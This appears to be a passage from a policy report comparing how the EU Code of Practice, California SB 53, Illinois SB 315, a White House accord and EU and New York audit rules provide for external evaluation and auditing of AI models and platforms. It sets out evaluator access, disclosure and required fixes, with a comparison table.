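Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, face newer and less specific rules. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers due to follow a year later.

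As Charnock and colleagues note, the Code's signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The developer chooses the evaluators, and can skip external evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Evaluation teams are supposed to get adequate time, information and access, which may include access to a model's internal activity. This could amount to white-box access, but the developer has a lot of say in what is adequate.

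The Code also covers outside evaluators who test a model after its release. Signatories are to give a suitable number of these evaluators free access and must not retaliate against them for their tests or published findings, provided they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. Developers send full reports to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk.

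California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it had used none. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it doesn't cover what they tell an outside evaluator.

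Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues listed among regulatory requirements in September 2026, has a similar provision on safety frameworks but also requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". "Retain" implies that the developer hires the auditor. The clauses they quote don't specify what the auditor may see or what happens after a bad result. An audit of compliance could also become the kind of procedural check common in the first European audits, confirming that a developer has described its safeguards without testing whether they work.

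The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. A promise to hire an auditor also doesn't establish what the auditor can see, what the public will learn or whether the company must act on the findings.

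### Inside access, outsiders' rights and tested fixes

The table compares the four regimes with the most detailed terms.

| Regime | Who chooses and pays | Guaranteed access | What becomes public | Required response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring audits | The employer or vendor | Records of whom the tool selected or how it scored them | A summary of the ratios | None under this law |
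| EU platform audits | The platform | All relevant data and premises | The audit report and the platform's response, with possible redactions | Adopt the recommendations or explain why not |
| EU data access | Researchers apply and find their own funding; a regulator vets them for restricted data | Public data, and restricted data that a regulator approves | The researchers' results | None directly |
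| EU Code of Practice | The developer chooses; payment is negotiable | "Adequate" access to the model | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | Reduce any unacceptable risk before proceeding |

The EU's platform audits guarantee the deepest access, but only to auditors the platform has hired. The data-access rules help independent researchers more, although the process for requesting restricted data had yielded none by September. The Code's ban on retaliation is the most explicit protection for outside testers, but it binds only companies that chose to sign.

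None of these regimes generally requires a developer to repair a fault and have an outsider measure the result. The Code comes close, because a signatory that judges a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and repeat its risk analysis before going ahead. The signatory therefore tests the fix before release, which New York's law never requires. But the developer decides whether the risk was unacceptable and whether the new safeguards are good enough.

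The Digital Services Act lists testing and adapting algorithms as one way for a platform to reduce risk, but doesn't require it. If the Commission finds that a platform has breached the special duties for very large services, the platform must submit a plan to end the breach and commit to an independent audit of whether it has carried out the plan. The Commission reviews the plan, including the choice of auditor. But a platform could carry out every step and still leave the harm largely unchanged, unless the plan also requires someone to measure the harm again.
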